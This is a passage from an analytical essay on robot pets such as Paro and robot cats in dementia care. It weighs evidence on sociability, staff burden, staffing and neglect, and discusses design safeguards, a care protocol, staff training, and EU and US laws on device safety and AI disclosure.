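Robinson and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2013 with 40 residents of a retirement home. Some joined group sessions with Paro, led by an activities organiser, while others did activities such as bus trips, bingo and crafts. Loneliness fell significantly in the Paro group compared with the others. Because the comparison group also had activities and company, the fall is hard to attribute to just having something to do. Residents also talked to each other more when Paro was there than when the home's dog was, or when neither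 was.

A soft toy may also encourage contact between people. Takayanagi and colleagues compared Paro with a stuffed lion and found more interaction with staff in both groups, according to *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics*. *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO* adds that the researchers thought Paro might make staff more willing to communicate with residents, especially those with moderate dementia.

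Some of the clearest counts of conversations involve Sota, a small talking robot that isn't a pet. *Artificial intelligence-enabled social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia* describes a study that used voice recordings to count conversations before and after Sota arrived. Over four days, the average number of conversations with other residents rose from 1.5 to 10.3, and with care workers from 11.3 to 14.5. Four days is too short to rule out a novelty effect, and a talking robot may start conversations in ways that a purring robot cat doesn't. Still, researchers could easily use the same method to study robot pets.

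### Who else is in the room

In most studies of robot pets and conversation, somebody ran the session, such as an activities organiser in Robinson's trial. Staff in the Canadian dementia unit told Ohno and colleagues that residents rarely had social conversations with each other, and that Paro gave them something to talk about. But staff also started some of these conversations and made sure everyone got a turn. They expected that without this help the robot would end up "sitting in the corner of the room".

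Residents can be drawn to the researchers as well as the robot. In *How can robots facilitate physical, cognitive, and social engagement*, residents of an American nursing facility passed Paro around and talked about it to each other and to the research team. *Playfulness and disruptions* (Felding, Teupen and colleagues, 2025) describes five months of fieldwork with robot cats and dogs in a Danish nursing home. *The Woman with the Dog* (2024), apparently from the same fieldwork, argues that residents came to see the researcher and the robot as a single figure. If a resident cheered up when the two arrived, it's hard to tell whether she was pleased to see the robot or the researcher.

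Robots don't seem to replace human contact during facilitated sessions, because the resident gets both. The robot can even create contact that wouldn't otherwise happen. A recreational officer told Koh and colleagues that robot pets got staff into the rooms of residents who normally wouldn't let them in, and that staff could then sit down and talk with them. *IT'S MY BUDDY* (Hung and Chaudhury, 2019) describes patients in a Canadian hospital using Paro as a "conversation piece". These examples don't show what happens when staff leave a resident alone with the robot. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* (Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues, 2023) found three studies in which people became more sociable or more actively engaged in groups with Paro, but no such effect in similar individual sessions.

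Even in a group, a robot can draw a resident away from other company. A staff member in the Canadian unit once invited a resident called Ashley to teatime, which used to be her favourite. Ashley refused because she wanted to stay with Paro, which she described as "very gentle and kind". The staff member took this as a sign that Paro might help to soothe her. It could also be a small example of a robot displacing human contact, although Ashley may have had company around Paro too. Missing tea once hardly matters, but staff would want to know if she stopped going altogether.

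Staff also decide which residents get the human contact that comes with a robot. Hung and colleagues describe a Canadian home where staff invited only English-speaking residents to sessions with Paro, a robot seal. Mrs Zhang, who was 85 and spoke Mandarin, used to sit nearby and smile as she watched. When a researcher finally invited her, she hugged and kissed the robot, and told it about her white cat and how much she missed her family. If nobody had understood what she was saying, staff would have seen only that she enjoyed the robot.

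To find out whether robots replace human contact, researchers would need to record a resident's contact with people over a whole week. Suppose two Paro sessions a week each add 10 minutes of conversation, but staff feel she has had her share of attention and chat to her for 5 minutes less on each of the other five days. She would have 5 minutes less conversation over the week, but recordings made only during the sessions would show a gain of 20 minutes.

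### A trial in which staff stood back

The Japanese trial by Inoue and colleagues compared one session a week with three, and removed the facilitator as far as possible. The researchers invited 11 group homes and randomly assigned each of the six that took part to one of the two schedules. They analysed data from 85 of the 92 residents who started.

In each home, the chief care worker rated the severity of residents' symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 36, and the burden these symptoms placed on carers, from 0 to 60. Here are the average scores before and after the month, with the difference between the two groups' changes:

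| Outcome | Once a week (53 residents) | Three times a week (32 residents) | Difference in change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden on carers | 9.49 to 10.0 | 5.81 to 3.03 | −3.29 (−6.26 to −0.32) |
| Severity of symptoms | 8.53 to 8.75 | 5.44 to 3.69 | −1.98 (−4.10 to 0.15) |

Burden fell by 3.29 points more in the homes that had Paro more often, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.030). The difference in severity was not significant (p = 0.068), but Inoue and colleagues call it clinically meaningful and attribute the lack of significance to the small sample. They had wanted 147 participants, but the pandemic stopped the trial in March 2020, which cut its chance of detecting the expected effect from 80% to 59%. A larger trial might have confirmed the effect or found a smaller one. The difference in burden would no longer be significant after a standard correction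 for testing two outcomes, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025.

At the start, symptoms and burden were already much lower in the homes that got Paro three times a week. Only 5 of their 32 residents were in the two highest of Japan's five levels of care need, compared with 17 of 53 in the other homes. These differences don't obviously explain the improvement, since scores that are low by luck tend to rise the next time. But randomising six homes didn't produce similar groups, and a good or bad month in one home could have had a large effect on the result.

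The trial had no group without a robot, because the researchers thought earlier studies had already shown that Paro works. Scores barely changed with one hour-long session a week, so the trial gives no sign that it helped. The chief care workers must also have known how often the sessions took place, and they may have expected more from three a week. Shibata, a co-author, developed Paro and is technical director of a company called Intelligent System. According to the paper, he took no part in choosing the homes or in collecting or analysing the data.

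The researchers didn't measure human contact, which is the biggest gap in their evidence on displacement. Carers might have felt less burdened because calmer residents were easier to be with, and then spent more time talking to them. Inoue and colleagues suggest something like this when they speculate that less burdened carers would have more energy and patience. But carers might also have felt less burdened because residents were busy with the seal and needed them less. Either could produce the same burden score. The researchers could perhaps have used their audio recordings of the sessions to count how often staff spoke to residents, but the recordings wouldn't have covered the rest of the day.

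Inoue and colleagues cite earlier research in which carers' involvement made robots more effective, and they recommend training carers thoroughly before homes introduce the robots.

### Whether robots save staff any work

Supporters of care robots often claim that they improve residents' lives and also make care more efficient. Haltaufderheide and colleagues call this the "double-benefit argument". To test it, they searched for studies up to May 2021 and analysed 39 comparative reports with 1,791 participants. They found good evidence that Paro can improve some people's wellbeing, depending on who uses it and how. They found no evidence that robots relieved care workers of any tasks, or that homes used time saved by robots for other care. Their data didn't cover whether staff felt less burdened, so the review doesn't contradict the Japanese result on burden.

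Haltaufderheide and colleagues overstate the advantage of plush toys over robot pets. They write in their abstract that such devices are "far less effective than plush toys", but the studies they describe found few differences between Paro and a toy. They also call Paro far less cost-effective than a toy, based only on the Australian study, in which the two were almost equally cost-effective. The evidence gives homes little reason to expect savings from Paro, but it doesn't show that a toy works much better.

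James Wright, who described Ito's attachment to Paro, found that care robots could add to the work. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes his remark that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to move, clean and start them, explain them to residents repeatedly, supervise their use and put them away afterwards. Wright was writing about care robots in general, and a cheap robot cat needs less attention than most. Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026), a newspaper column, describes an exercise class at a home where a member of staff stood beside the humanoid robot Pepper and did the same movements as it led the class.

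Paro needs much of the same work. Wong, Hung and colleagues (2024), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Robots in Long-Term Care Homes*, reviewed 33 publications on what care staff think of robots, 11 of which covered Paro. Staff complained about having to clean and charge the robots, deal with faults, and teach and help residents to use them. Some found it inconvenient to carry Paro around. Staff in Ohno's study pointed out that they could simply hand a resident a teddy bear or a box of crayons, but not Paro.

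Some evidence points the other way. Wada and colleagues reported less burnout among nursing staff at a day centre that used Paro, but they studied only six people. In Koh and colleagues' Australian home, the recreational officers said that three sessions a week didn't disrupt their routine. However, they had steadier staffing than the nurses, and one thought the robots suited the dementia unit better than the general unit, where staff with 40 residents were constantly busy. Vogt and Koenig, who visited Japanese care homes in 2019, concluded that information technology saved carers' time but robots did not.

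Homes may struggle to use robot pets both to make residents more sociable and to save staff time. The evidence that robots make residents more sociable comes mostly from sessions that staff or researchers led, which take up staff time. A home saves time only if it leaves residents with the robot, and then it can't count on the same benefits. Haltaufderheide and colleagues think carers' work may simply shift towards supervising the technology. Ferm, Redmalm and Iversen studied the skills that carers use to bring residents and robot animals together. Carers need time for this, so a home can't save money by relying on these skills while giving staff no time to use them.

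A robot that makes work for staff is also a poor substitute for a carer, so homes have a reason not to use it at all. *The Woman with the Dog* describes robot pets as fragile technologies that fall out of use if people in the home stop looking after them. A busy home may be at least as likely to leave its Paro, a robot seal, in a cupboard as to use it in place of staff. Joy for All pets are easier to leave out for residents. The Australian home kept its robots in a visible place, where residents could pet them without waiting for a session. This takes less work, but it also makes it easier for a resident to spend hours with a robot without anyone noticing.

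### How little time trial residents spent with a robot

Overuse is hard to study in trials because participants spend so little time with the robot. In the Australian trial by Moyle and colleagues, each resident's planned sessions added up to 7.5 hours over ten weeks. In the Japanese trial, four or five participants shared a robot that was available for at most three hours a week, so an equal share would be at most 36 to 45 minutes each.

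The table compares these schedules with that of a resident who keeps a robot cat beside her for eight hours a day, an invented but realistic figure. It counts the Japanese trial's month as four weeks.

| Setting | Time with the robot per week | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Australian trial, ten weeks | 45 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| Japanese trial, three sessions a week | 36–45 minutes | 2.4–3 hours |
| Japanese trial, one session a week | 12–15 minutes | 48–60 minutes |
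| Canadian dementia unit, four weeks | 10–20 minutes | 40–80 minutes |
| Australian home with robot cats and dogs, six weeks | 15–60 minutes | 1.5–6 hours |
| Resident's own robot cat, ten weeks | 56 hours | 560 hours |

The woman with her own cat would have more time with it on the first day than a resident in the Australian trial had with Paro in ten weeks. Over ten weeks, she would have about 75 times as much.

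Most of these figures are upper limits or averages. The Australian home held up to three sessions a week, and some residents may have had fewer. In the Japanese trial, the researchers counted watching as taking part, so one resident could have held Paro for half the session while another only watched. They acknowledge having no objective measure of how much anyone used the robot. So even the claim that more Paro is better is based on how often it was in the room, not how long people spent with it.

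Such short sessions also limit how much displacement a trial could find. Residents in the Australian trial had Paro for only 45 minutes a week, so it could have replaced at most 45 minutes of conversation. A home that leaves robot cats with residents all day could displace far more. The trials can't show whether people get bored after 100 hours, start to ignore visitors, or do well. Bradwell and colleagues' trial in Cornwall came closer to ordinary use, but staff left most of the usage calendars blank, so nobody can tell which residents had the robots for long.

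A full record of the hours residents spend with robots wouldn't be enough to measure overuse, because even ten minutes with a robot cat is too long for a woman who was asking for the toilet. Researchers should therefore also record what a resident needed when she was given the robot, and whether anyone came to help.

### Staff numbers in homes with robots

The best evidence on whether homes cut staff comes from Japan, though it isn't specifically about robot pets. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, used a 2017 survey of about 860 nursing homes. Comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, since a well-run home might both buy robots and attract staff. The researchers therefore used differences in how many robots regional governments planned to subsidise, which pushed some homes to buy them for reasons that had little to do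 with how well they were run.

By this method, homes that adopted robots had about 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, according to *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an account from Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford centre where one of the researchers works. Total employment was about 26% higher, and the homes had less trouble keeping staff. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, used data on the same homes over time and also found higher employment in those with robots. Care workers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks, and the homes used restraints less.

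These findings are good evidence that robots in care homes do not always lead to job cuts, but they are much weaker evidence about robot pets. Eggleston and colleagues put robots into three groups: those that help to lift people, those that help people move around, and those that monitor or communicate. The last group includes social robots as well as sensors that alert staff when someone gets out of bed. Lee and colleagues found the strongest link with employment for monitoring robots. A robot cat, unlike a bed sensor, may give staff a reason not to go to a resident.

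Japanese law requires nursing homes to have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, so a home already at the minimum couldn't have replaced carers with robots. Homes elsewhere may have more freedom to cut staff. All of the extra staff in the Japanese study were on flexible, often part-time contracts, so 26% more employees may not have meant 26% more hours of care. Residents might also see more unfamiliar faces, although better staff retention would have the opposite effect.

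Denmark might be a better place to look for an effect of robot pets on staffing. Felding and colleagues report that more than 80% of Danish nursing homes have bought a Paro. Most homes there are public and run by local authorities, so staffing records from before and after each purchase may well exist. Researchers should then be able to check, without a new trial, whether homes with a Paro went on to cut staff faster than homes that hadn't bought one yet. However, a single Paro in a home might have too small an effect to detect, particularly if it was rarely used.

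### Whether families visit less

In Turkle's account, Tim found it easier to leave his mother once she had Paro. Koh and colleagues found a similar case in a recent Australian study. The daughter who credited a robot dog with meeting her mother's need also said that it "lets her off the hook". She felt relieved and under less pressure to support her mother during visits.

She described what visits were like and didn't say that she came less often. Feeling less pressure could make visits easier and encourage her to keep coming, since few people look forward to spending an hour trying to cheer up someone who won't leave her room. It could also make a missed visit feel less serious. The study doesn't report how often she came before and after the dog arrived, so we can't tell whether she visited more or less often.

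The study was also unlikely to include relatives who had stopped coming, because family members had to visit at least three times during the six weeks of robot sessions to take part. A son who visited every Sunday before his mother got a robot cat, but only twice during those six weeks, would have been excluded. The rule was reasonable, since Koh and colleagues wanted to interview people who had seen the robots in use. Only one relative took part. To study visits, researchers could instead use the signing-in books that many homes keep, which would also cover relatives who stopped coming.

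### Recorded cases of neglect

None of the studies described here documents a home that cut staff because it had a robot pet, or a resident who went without care because of one. The closest case is the Canadian home where Hung and colleagues found that staff had been leaving Paro with residents unsupervised. The researchers had no safety concerns and reported no unmet needs, but they saw the practice as a sign that homes could come to use robots as a passive substitute for human contact. Some care staff in Wong and colleagues' review feared that a robot would replace human functions, but they were talking about PR2, which has arms and can hand out medicines and help move people.

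Such neglect may still have happened. Research is a poor way to find it, because homes that take part probably care more than most about using robots well, and staff are likely to behave better when a researcher is there. Inspection reports, complaints and court cases would be better places to look, but even these might not mention the robot. If a woman sat in wet clothes for two hours with a robot cat on her lap, an inspector would rightly report the two hours but might not consider the cat relevant.

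It would also be easy to blame a robot for neglect that had another cause. The Danish home that Felding and colleagues studied had robot pets, too few staff, and hardly any social activities, so an outsider could have mistaken it for the kind of home that critics warn about. The home had stopped the activities and volunteer visits because of the pandemic. The pandemic had also worsened the staff shortage, as had a nurses' strike that ended shortly before the fieldwork began.

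## Safeguards in design, in use and in law

Manufacturers decide how a robot looks and sounds, so they can stop a robot cat from meowing as if it were hungry, but better design can't end a staff shortage. Care homes decide which residents get a robot and who sits with them, and governments can make rules for both manufacturers and homes. *Social and Assistive Robotics in Dementia Care* (2016) argued that developers should address ethical and legal problems early to prevent inappropriate use later. Since then, people have proposed many safeguards, most of which sound sensible, but researchers have tested very few.

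### Features that give the machine away

Wang and colleagues suggest that designers could keep some machine-like features as an ethical limit on realism. A visible seam, a plastic nose or a jerky movement might help a resident work out that her cat isn't alive, so this proposal addresses deception.

CuDDler, a robotic bear that looks like an ordinary plush toy, is an existing example. In one Australian study, five women with dementia had it for half an hour, three times a week, for five weeks. The study found no statistically significant fall in their agitation, but with only five people it was very unlikely to find one. It also didn't compare CuDDler with a more realistic bear, so it can't show whether looking like a toy made the robot less effective.

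Fewer people would probably accept a robot that looked less like a real animal. One Irish care professional told Koh and colleagues that "it has to look like the animals that you're trying to mimic", especially for someone with dementia.

Visible machinery also seems unlikely to inform the people who most need it. A reporter for Quartz who handled Paro noticed the soft noise of its motors and the sensors on its whiskers, and thought nobody in normal cognitive health could mistake it for an animal. Some residents do mistake it for one, though, and others have felt a robot cat's hard plastic and decided it was injured. Machine features would probably most help people in the early stages of dementia, who can still tell from them that the robot isn't an animal. These people are also the most likely to feel tricked later, so the features seem worth including even if they do little for anyone else.

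### An animal nobody has owned

Paro is a seal partly because almost nobody has had a bad experience with a seal, whereas a robot dog might remind someone of a bite. An unfamiliar animal might also deceive fewer people, because a live seal in a day room is implausible and no resident has a pet seal to confuse it with. Wang and colleagues suspect that robots seem more real when they remind people of their former pets, but say this still needs testing.

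But someone who has never touched a seal doesn't know how one should feel or move, so she is less likely to notice that something is wrong. In a Japanese study that Wang and colleagues cite, a woman with dementia asked whether Paro was a seal. When her carer asked where she thought it came from, she guessed "maybe somewhere cold". The seal shape also doesn't stop people from thinking of their own families and pets. Quartz reports that some patients call Paro by the name of a child, or of a cat they used to have.

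The drawback of a seal shape is that some people have no interest in seals, as the Australian home with a Paro in its cupboard found. Nobody seems to have compared the same robot in the body of a seal and of a cat. Until someone does, it makes more sense to choose the animal to suit the person. A seal might be better for a woman who is afraid of dogs, or who, if given a robot cat, would go looking for the cat she had in 1985.

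### Fewer sounds that ask for help

The strongest design proposal is to change the sounds, because it addresses a documented harm. Several residents have become distressed by meowing that they took for hunger or pain. A manufacturer could replace the meow with a purr, which people with dementia in one Swedish study generally took as a sign that the cat was calm.

Some robots are programmed to ask for help in words. Wang and colleagues mention Ryan, a humanoid robot scripted to say it was feeling hungry. The designers presumably meant this to be charming, but a person who believed it might try to feed the robot.

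A robot's cries can also draw a user's attention away from other people. Sherry Turkle's research team gave a robotic doll called My Real Baby to 82-year-old Edna while her two-year-old great-granddaughter was visiting. Edna usually doted on the girl, but according to Quartz, she spent several hours fussing over the doll's cries and ignoring the child's pleas for food and attention. Few other cases show so directly how a robot's design can have this effect, though this was one woman on one day, and Quartz doesn't say whether she had dementia.

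A quieter robot has a drawback, because people may enjoy being needed and a robot that never seems to need anything can't offer this. Randy Griffin, a nurse who created the first American training programme for Paro, says that people often tell it not to cry, and that this lets them take care of something.

A good compromise would be a robot that the person can always soothe from her chair, such as one that whimpers until she strokes it. The residents who became distressed were those who couldn't find a way to stop the noise. A separate switch for each sound would also help, since a carer could turn off the meow and keep the purr. So far, only families and care homes have tried silencing robots, and they did it to solve a problem rather than to measure the effect.

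### Limits on cuteness

Paro, Lovot and most other robots in Wang and colleagues' review have some baby-like features, such as large eyes, a round face or an oversized head. These features make adults want to look after whatever has them. Wang and colleagues worry that this response could override what a person knows about the robot. They suggest that cuteness might therefore be a "dark pattern", a design that influences people without their conscious agreement.

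Cuteness can also make people feel that a robot is beneath them. For *Development of an ethical framework for the use of social robots*, Ware, Rigaud and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 professionals who had used robots in nursing homes and geriatric hospitals in and around Paris. Two of them said that Paro looked too childlike and that residents preferred NAO, a small humanoid robot. In Canada, two residents told Hung and colleagues that Lovot was for people who were "more needy" than they were.

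"Dark pattern" seems too harsh a name for a toy cat's big eyes. The manufacturer has already sold the cat and gains nothing if a resident strokes it for another hour. A company that charges a monthly fee gains from attachment, so its robots deserve more suspicion. A rule against large eyes would be hard to write, but it would be quite easy to write one against particular behaviour. For example, a robot shouldn't plead when someone puts it down, cry when someone switches it off, or ask its owner to renew a subscription.

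The English study by van Maris and colleagues comes closest to a test. The robot Pepper showed emotions in some sessions and not in others, which made no apparent difference to how much people accepted it, how they saw the interaction or how attached they became. That suggests designers could tone down a robot's emotions with little loss of acceptance. But the study was small and wasn't about people with dementia, and the researchers had deliberately kept the displays mild.

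### Rest periods and use logs

A robot could limit overuse by going to sleep after, say, 40 minutes and not waking for an hour. This would also give a resident's carers a natural moment to suggest another activity.

A motionless robot can be upsetting. Wang and colleagues report that one person with dementia described an unresponsive robot dog as "dead, poor old sod". Others thought that a robot called Miro might be sick when it was off. A designer could avoid this by making the sleeping robot appear to breathe, but that would add another sign of life to mislead people. A timer would also stop the robot whether a resident has had enough or is frightened at three in the morning and has nobody else to hold on to.

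A log seems better than a timer. Paro already has touch sensors, so it could record when someone is handling it without recording any speech. Staff could then see that a resident had spent six hours with it on Sunday, and ask why. A log would also save staff from filling in usage calendars, as they did in the Cornish trial. It wouldn't make the resident less comfortable, but it would take away some of her privacy. The Irish staff weren't worried about privacy because their robots stored no personal information. Somebody would still have to read the log and act on it. No study described here has tried either rest periods or logs.

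### Honest answers from robots that talk

Unlike a purring robot cat, a talking robot makes claims, and people can ask it questions. If a resident asks whether it is real or whether it loves her, designers could have it answer briefly and truthfully, then offer something it can do. For example, it could say, "I'm a robot, so I can't love people, but I can play that song you like." The aim is to reduce deception and the misplaced trust that can follow from it.

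Honesty is more complicated when a person secretly controls the robot. Operators sometimes direct NAO's speech and movements from a computer, which is called the Wizard of Oz technique. A psychologist told Ware and colleagues that many patients think NAO works on its own. Staff try to explain the arrangement by comparing it to a remote control or a cordless phone.

Another psychologist thought that patients sometimes tell a robot things to avoid saying them directly to a carer. If an operator is listening, the patient is confiding in a stranger, and it is much more important for the patient to know about the operator than about the motors.

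An honest answer might spoil the comfort, sound like a rejection to a resident, or not register at all. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving a robot two scripts and comparing how people react, but none of the studies described here did so.

### Before a resident gets a robot cat

Homes can't redesign the robots they already own, so much depends on how they use them. Ware and colleagues turned their interviews into recommendations, and Hung, Koh and Wang and their colleagues have made others. Put together, they suggest a protocol of seven steps:

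1. Assess the person.
2. Obtain consent, assent or a proxy's decision.
3. Introduce the robot truthfully, without insisting.
4. Set a purpose and a time.
5. Watch for signs of dependence.
6. Record human contact.
7. Plan how to withdraw the robot.

Rose is an invented care home resident. She is 84, has moderate dementia, kept cats all her life and is unsteady on her feet. She starts pacing the corridor at about four every afternoon, and the staff are thinking of offering her a robot cat.

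Staff should first find out why Rose paces, in case she is in pain or needs the toilet. They should also ask about her history, since someone who was once scratched badly may not want a cat near her. One French doctor warned that taking a robot away could cause intense anxiety in people with psychotic disorders. For Rose, the obvious risk is a fall. Staff should note how she normally eats, sleeps and spends her time with visitors, so they can later judge whether the cat has changed anything. Trying a soft toy cat first would also be sensible.

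Next, they need her agreement. A doctor in the French study described consent as understanding the situation, weighing the alternatives, making a choice and sticking to it. Rose might manage the first three on a good morning but forget the conversation by lunch. Staff should still ask her, then look for assent each time they bring the cat.

The French professionals disagreed widely about what counts as assent. A geriatrician treated even slight disagreement as a refusal. An activity leader thought a session might be worth continuing if people didn't scream, cry or try to leave. One psychologist sometimes placed the robot on a seated patient and watched the reaction. The geriatrician's standard is much safer, because a frail woman may be unable to push a robot off her lap, and her silence doesn't show that she wants it there. Staff would learn more about what Rose wants by putting the cat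 on a table within her reach and waiting.

Hung and colleagues describe a more careful way to judge what someone wants when he can't speak for himself. Mr Lee had advanced dementia and no family. A care aide who knew him well noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when other residents used a Lovot, and remembered that he liked touching things. The aide argued for including him, and staff then watched for signs of refusal, such as turning away. The paper states that guardians or next of kin gave written consent for participants, so it isn't clear who consented for Mr Lee. His case still shows why homes shouldn't automatically exclude people who have nobody to sign a form. Hung and colleagues admit that staff can misread smiles, so it helps if two people who know the resident agree on what his reactions mean.

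If Rose can't decide for herself, someone else has to, guided by what she would have wanted. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the decision-maker to consider her past and present wishes, and to consult the people who care for her where practicable. Staff might ask her daughter whether Rose used to enjoy toys and jokes, and how she felt about people humouring her.

The daughter should answer on Rose's behalf, not give her own view. Hung and colleagues describe a son who found it embarrassing and childish that his mother played with Paro, though she was delighted with it. After talking with his siblings, he accepted that she wanted to take part. Telling families before the robot arrives may prevent some of these arguments. One French professional praised a home for holding a meeting to show relatives the seal, so that they wouldn't be puzzled when they saw it later.

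### When she says that the cat is hungry

All 20 French professionals agreed that staff should present a robot openly as a robot, but most thought that repeatedly saying so would be counterproductive. Wang and colleagues advise staff to mention what the robot does without getting too technical, check how the person is that day, and go along with a mistaken belief without encouraging it.

A carer might sit down next to Rose and say, "This is a robot cat. It purrs when you stroke it." The carer then strokes it herself and lets Rose decide what to do. The cat is meant to help Rose settle at her worst time of day, so the plan is 25 minutes with a carer beside her, starting at four. Writing down the purpose and the plan makes it easier to notice when somebody starts using the cat to keep her quiet before breakfast.

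On the third afternoon the cat meows, and Rose says it's hungry. The carer should first consider whether Rose is hungry, since it is some hours after lunch. The carer could say, "He's a robot, so he doesn't need food. Would you like a biscuit?" If Rose laughs or takes the biscuit, the carer may not need to say anything more.

If Rose frowns and says the cat must be starving, telling her again that he's a robot probably won't help. The carer could say, "He doesn't need anything just now," and ask what her own cats used to eat. That reply is true and doesn't require Rose to give up her belief. Promising to feed the cat later would be a mistake, because Rose might remember and wait for it.

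If Rose gets up to fetch milk, the carer should walk with her. Blocking her way would upset her, and she could fall if she went alone, which is what staff feared when the Irish resident did the same thing. Afterwards, the carer should silence the cat's meow. Some homes would put a bowl beside the chair, which might stop the trips to the kitchen but would also help to convince Rose that the cat eats. The bowl seems reasonable only if silencing the cat doesn't work and Rose is still anxious. If she still sets off for milk alone after the home has tried everything, the home should take the cat away.

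Some of the French study's advice doesn't fit its own principle of openness. Ware and colleagues recommend humour when a robot breaks down, such as saying that "our friend here might need a break". This is harmless with people who get the joke, but Rose might think the cat is ill, so the carer would do better to tell her that the battery is flat.

### Keeping count, and knowing when to stop

Staff should agree in advance which changes in Rose's habits would make them act. Two missed meals in a week, or one attempt to reach the kitchen alone, might justify a meeting the same day. These thresholds are guesses, and a home would have to adjust them.

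Recording human contact need not take much effort. Carers could note how long people spend with Rose on three ordinary days before she gets the robot cat, and on three days each month afterwards. If people used to sit with her for 40 minutes a day and now sit with her for 25, she has lost company, however calm she looks. The visitors' book would show whether her daughter still comes on Sundays.

The home should also decide how it would take the cat away before Rose sees it. Someone has to know who owns it, whether it goes with her if she moves, and where the spare is. If the cat has to go, staff could shorten the sessions over a few weeks and give her something else she likes in the same time slot, with the same carer. If it breaks, they can tell her so and offer the spare. Ware and colleagues recommend regular team meetings about problems like these, including distress at losing the robot.

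All this takes time. Five 25-minute sessions a week take just over two hours per resident, so ten residents would need about 21 hours, more than half of a full-time job. One French psychologist said her team never left a patient with dementia alone with a robot. But a geriatrician in the same study described staff who used Paro only at night so that it wouldn't interfere with their daytime work, and few homes have someone free to sit with a resident at night.

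A home that can't manage the whole protocol should at least check what the resident needs before offering the cat, introduce it as a robot, turn off any sound that upsets her, and make one named person responsible for stopping its use. The recommendations come mostly from professionals' experience. Ware and colleagues call theirs preliminary, and they didn't interview residents or families. Nobody has shown that residents do better in homes that follow the recommendations.

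### Training the people who use them

McKnight's, a trade publication for the care industry, reports that one distributor in Denmark requires carers, as a condition of having Paro, to discuss whether to tell patients that it's a robot and whether they may leave patients alone with it. Sharkey and Wood describe a similar requirement for buyers in Europe to take training. This is a clever place to put a safeguard, because the distributor deals with every buyer and no government has to pass a law.

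But the condition works only at the time of purchase. Discussing whether to leave residents alone with Paro doesn't commit anyone to an answer, and the carers who took part may have left within two years. Good practice lapsed in one Canadian home even after a research project, so a discussion on the day of purchase may have little lasting effect. A distributor could strengthen the condition by offering repairs only to homes that had trained their new staff.

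Elsewhere, training seems to concentrate on how to operate the robot. The French professionals complained that manufacturers' materials covered technical matters and neglected the carer's role. None of them had helped choose their workplace's robot, and one psychologist said it had "invited itself" in. The professionals wanted short videos and role-play, partly because someone has to cover for every carer who is away on a course.

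Better courses exist. Ware and colleagues mention a free online course on robots in health care, which 185 people completed. Participants reported knowing more afterwards, though this doesn't show that they treated patients differently. In *Ethical challenges in integrating social robots in geriatric care*, Dacunha, Ware and colleagues describe a module for staff who work with older people that covers the ethical problems.

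General principles are easier to agree on than to apply. *Development and pilot validation of a European ethical framework for decision-making* presents a framework for dementia care that covers dignity, autonomy, consent and several other values. Outside experts rated it 0.96 out of 1 for relevance but only 0.75 for applicability. When a resident heads for the kitchen, a carer probably needs something to say more than another list of values.

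### What medical device law covers

Whether medical device law applies to a robot pet depends mainly on what the manufacturer claims it is for. Koh and colleagues point out that the FDA regulates Paro as a medical device but not Joy for All pets. A manufacturer can sell a robot cat as a companion without coming under device law, but the law would probably apply if it sold the same cat as a treatment for agitation in dementia.

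Classing a robot pet as a medical device creates legal duties. In the European Union, manufacturers must evaluate the clinical evidence, manage risks and report serious incidents. They also may not advertise properties the device lacks, which would plausibly rule out a claim that Paro loves its owner. In the United States, manufacturers and nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But if a resident cries all evening because someone took her robot seal away, her distress would rarely count as a serious injury, so the most typical harm would go unreported.

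Ordinary product safety law still applies to cheaper robot pets. Since December 2024, the EU's general rules have required companies to consider risks to vulnerable consumers, including older people and people with disabilities. These rules are likely to cover a battery that overheats or an eye that comes loose. No regulator seems to have said whether they could also cover risks from how a person responds to the robot, such as going to the kitchen for milk when it meows.

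### Whether a robot cat counts as AI

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act look relevant to robot pets. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age or disability, if they materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Since August 2026, it has also required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system.

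A simple robot cat probably isn't an AI system under the EU AI Act. The definition covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and the Act's preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A cat that purrs whenever someone presses its back is following such a rule. Lovot, which recognises faces, almost certainly counts as an AI system. Paro is hard to classify because it learns which actions lead to stroking and repeats them, but a lawyer could argue that this is also a fixed rule.

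The ban is narrow even for the robots it covers. Suppose an AI-powered cat cries for food, and a resident breaks her hip on the way to fetch some. The cat changed her behaviour and the harm is significant, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the system exploited her vulnerability. The manufacturer would reply that the cat cries the same way to everyone. That reply might fail, because the ban applies to harmful effects as well as harmful aims, but the outcome is uncertain.

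The disclosure rule is poorly suited to people with dementia. It doesn't apply where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, although under the preamble, providers should take account of vulnerable groups they expect to use the system. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, and the Act doesn't require anyone to repeat it, so a resident who forgets it within a minute isn't entitled to another.

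The Act's stricter duties for high-risk AI could apply to some robots that are medical devices, but only if an outside body has to assess them. Those duties won't begin for such products before August 2027.

### American laws written for chatbots

New York and California have passed laws about companion chatbots, and both could apply to a talking robot. New York's took effect in November 2025. It covers AI systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue. These systems must tell users they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues.

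California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers systems that converse like humans and can meet a person's social needs over many interactions. These systems must disclose that they are artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking they were human. The law exempts voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship, but a robot companion that remembers its owner's grandchildren would probably not qualify.

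New York's repeated reminders suit people with poor memories better than Europe's single notice, but they could upset someone who learns every three hours, as if for the first time, that her friend is a machine. California's test depends on what a reasonable person would believe, so it may not protect the residents who are most easily misled. Both state laws are about mistaking a machine for a human, and neither applies to a robot that only barks. A talking robot dog could say that it isn't human without giving its owner any reason to doubt that it's a dog.

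### Voluntary standards

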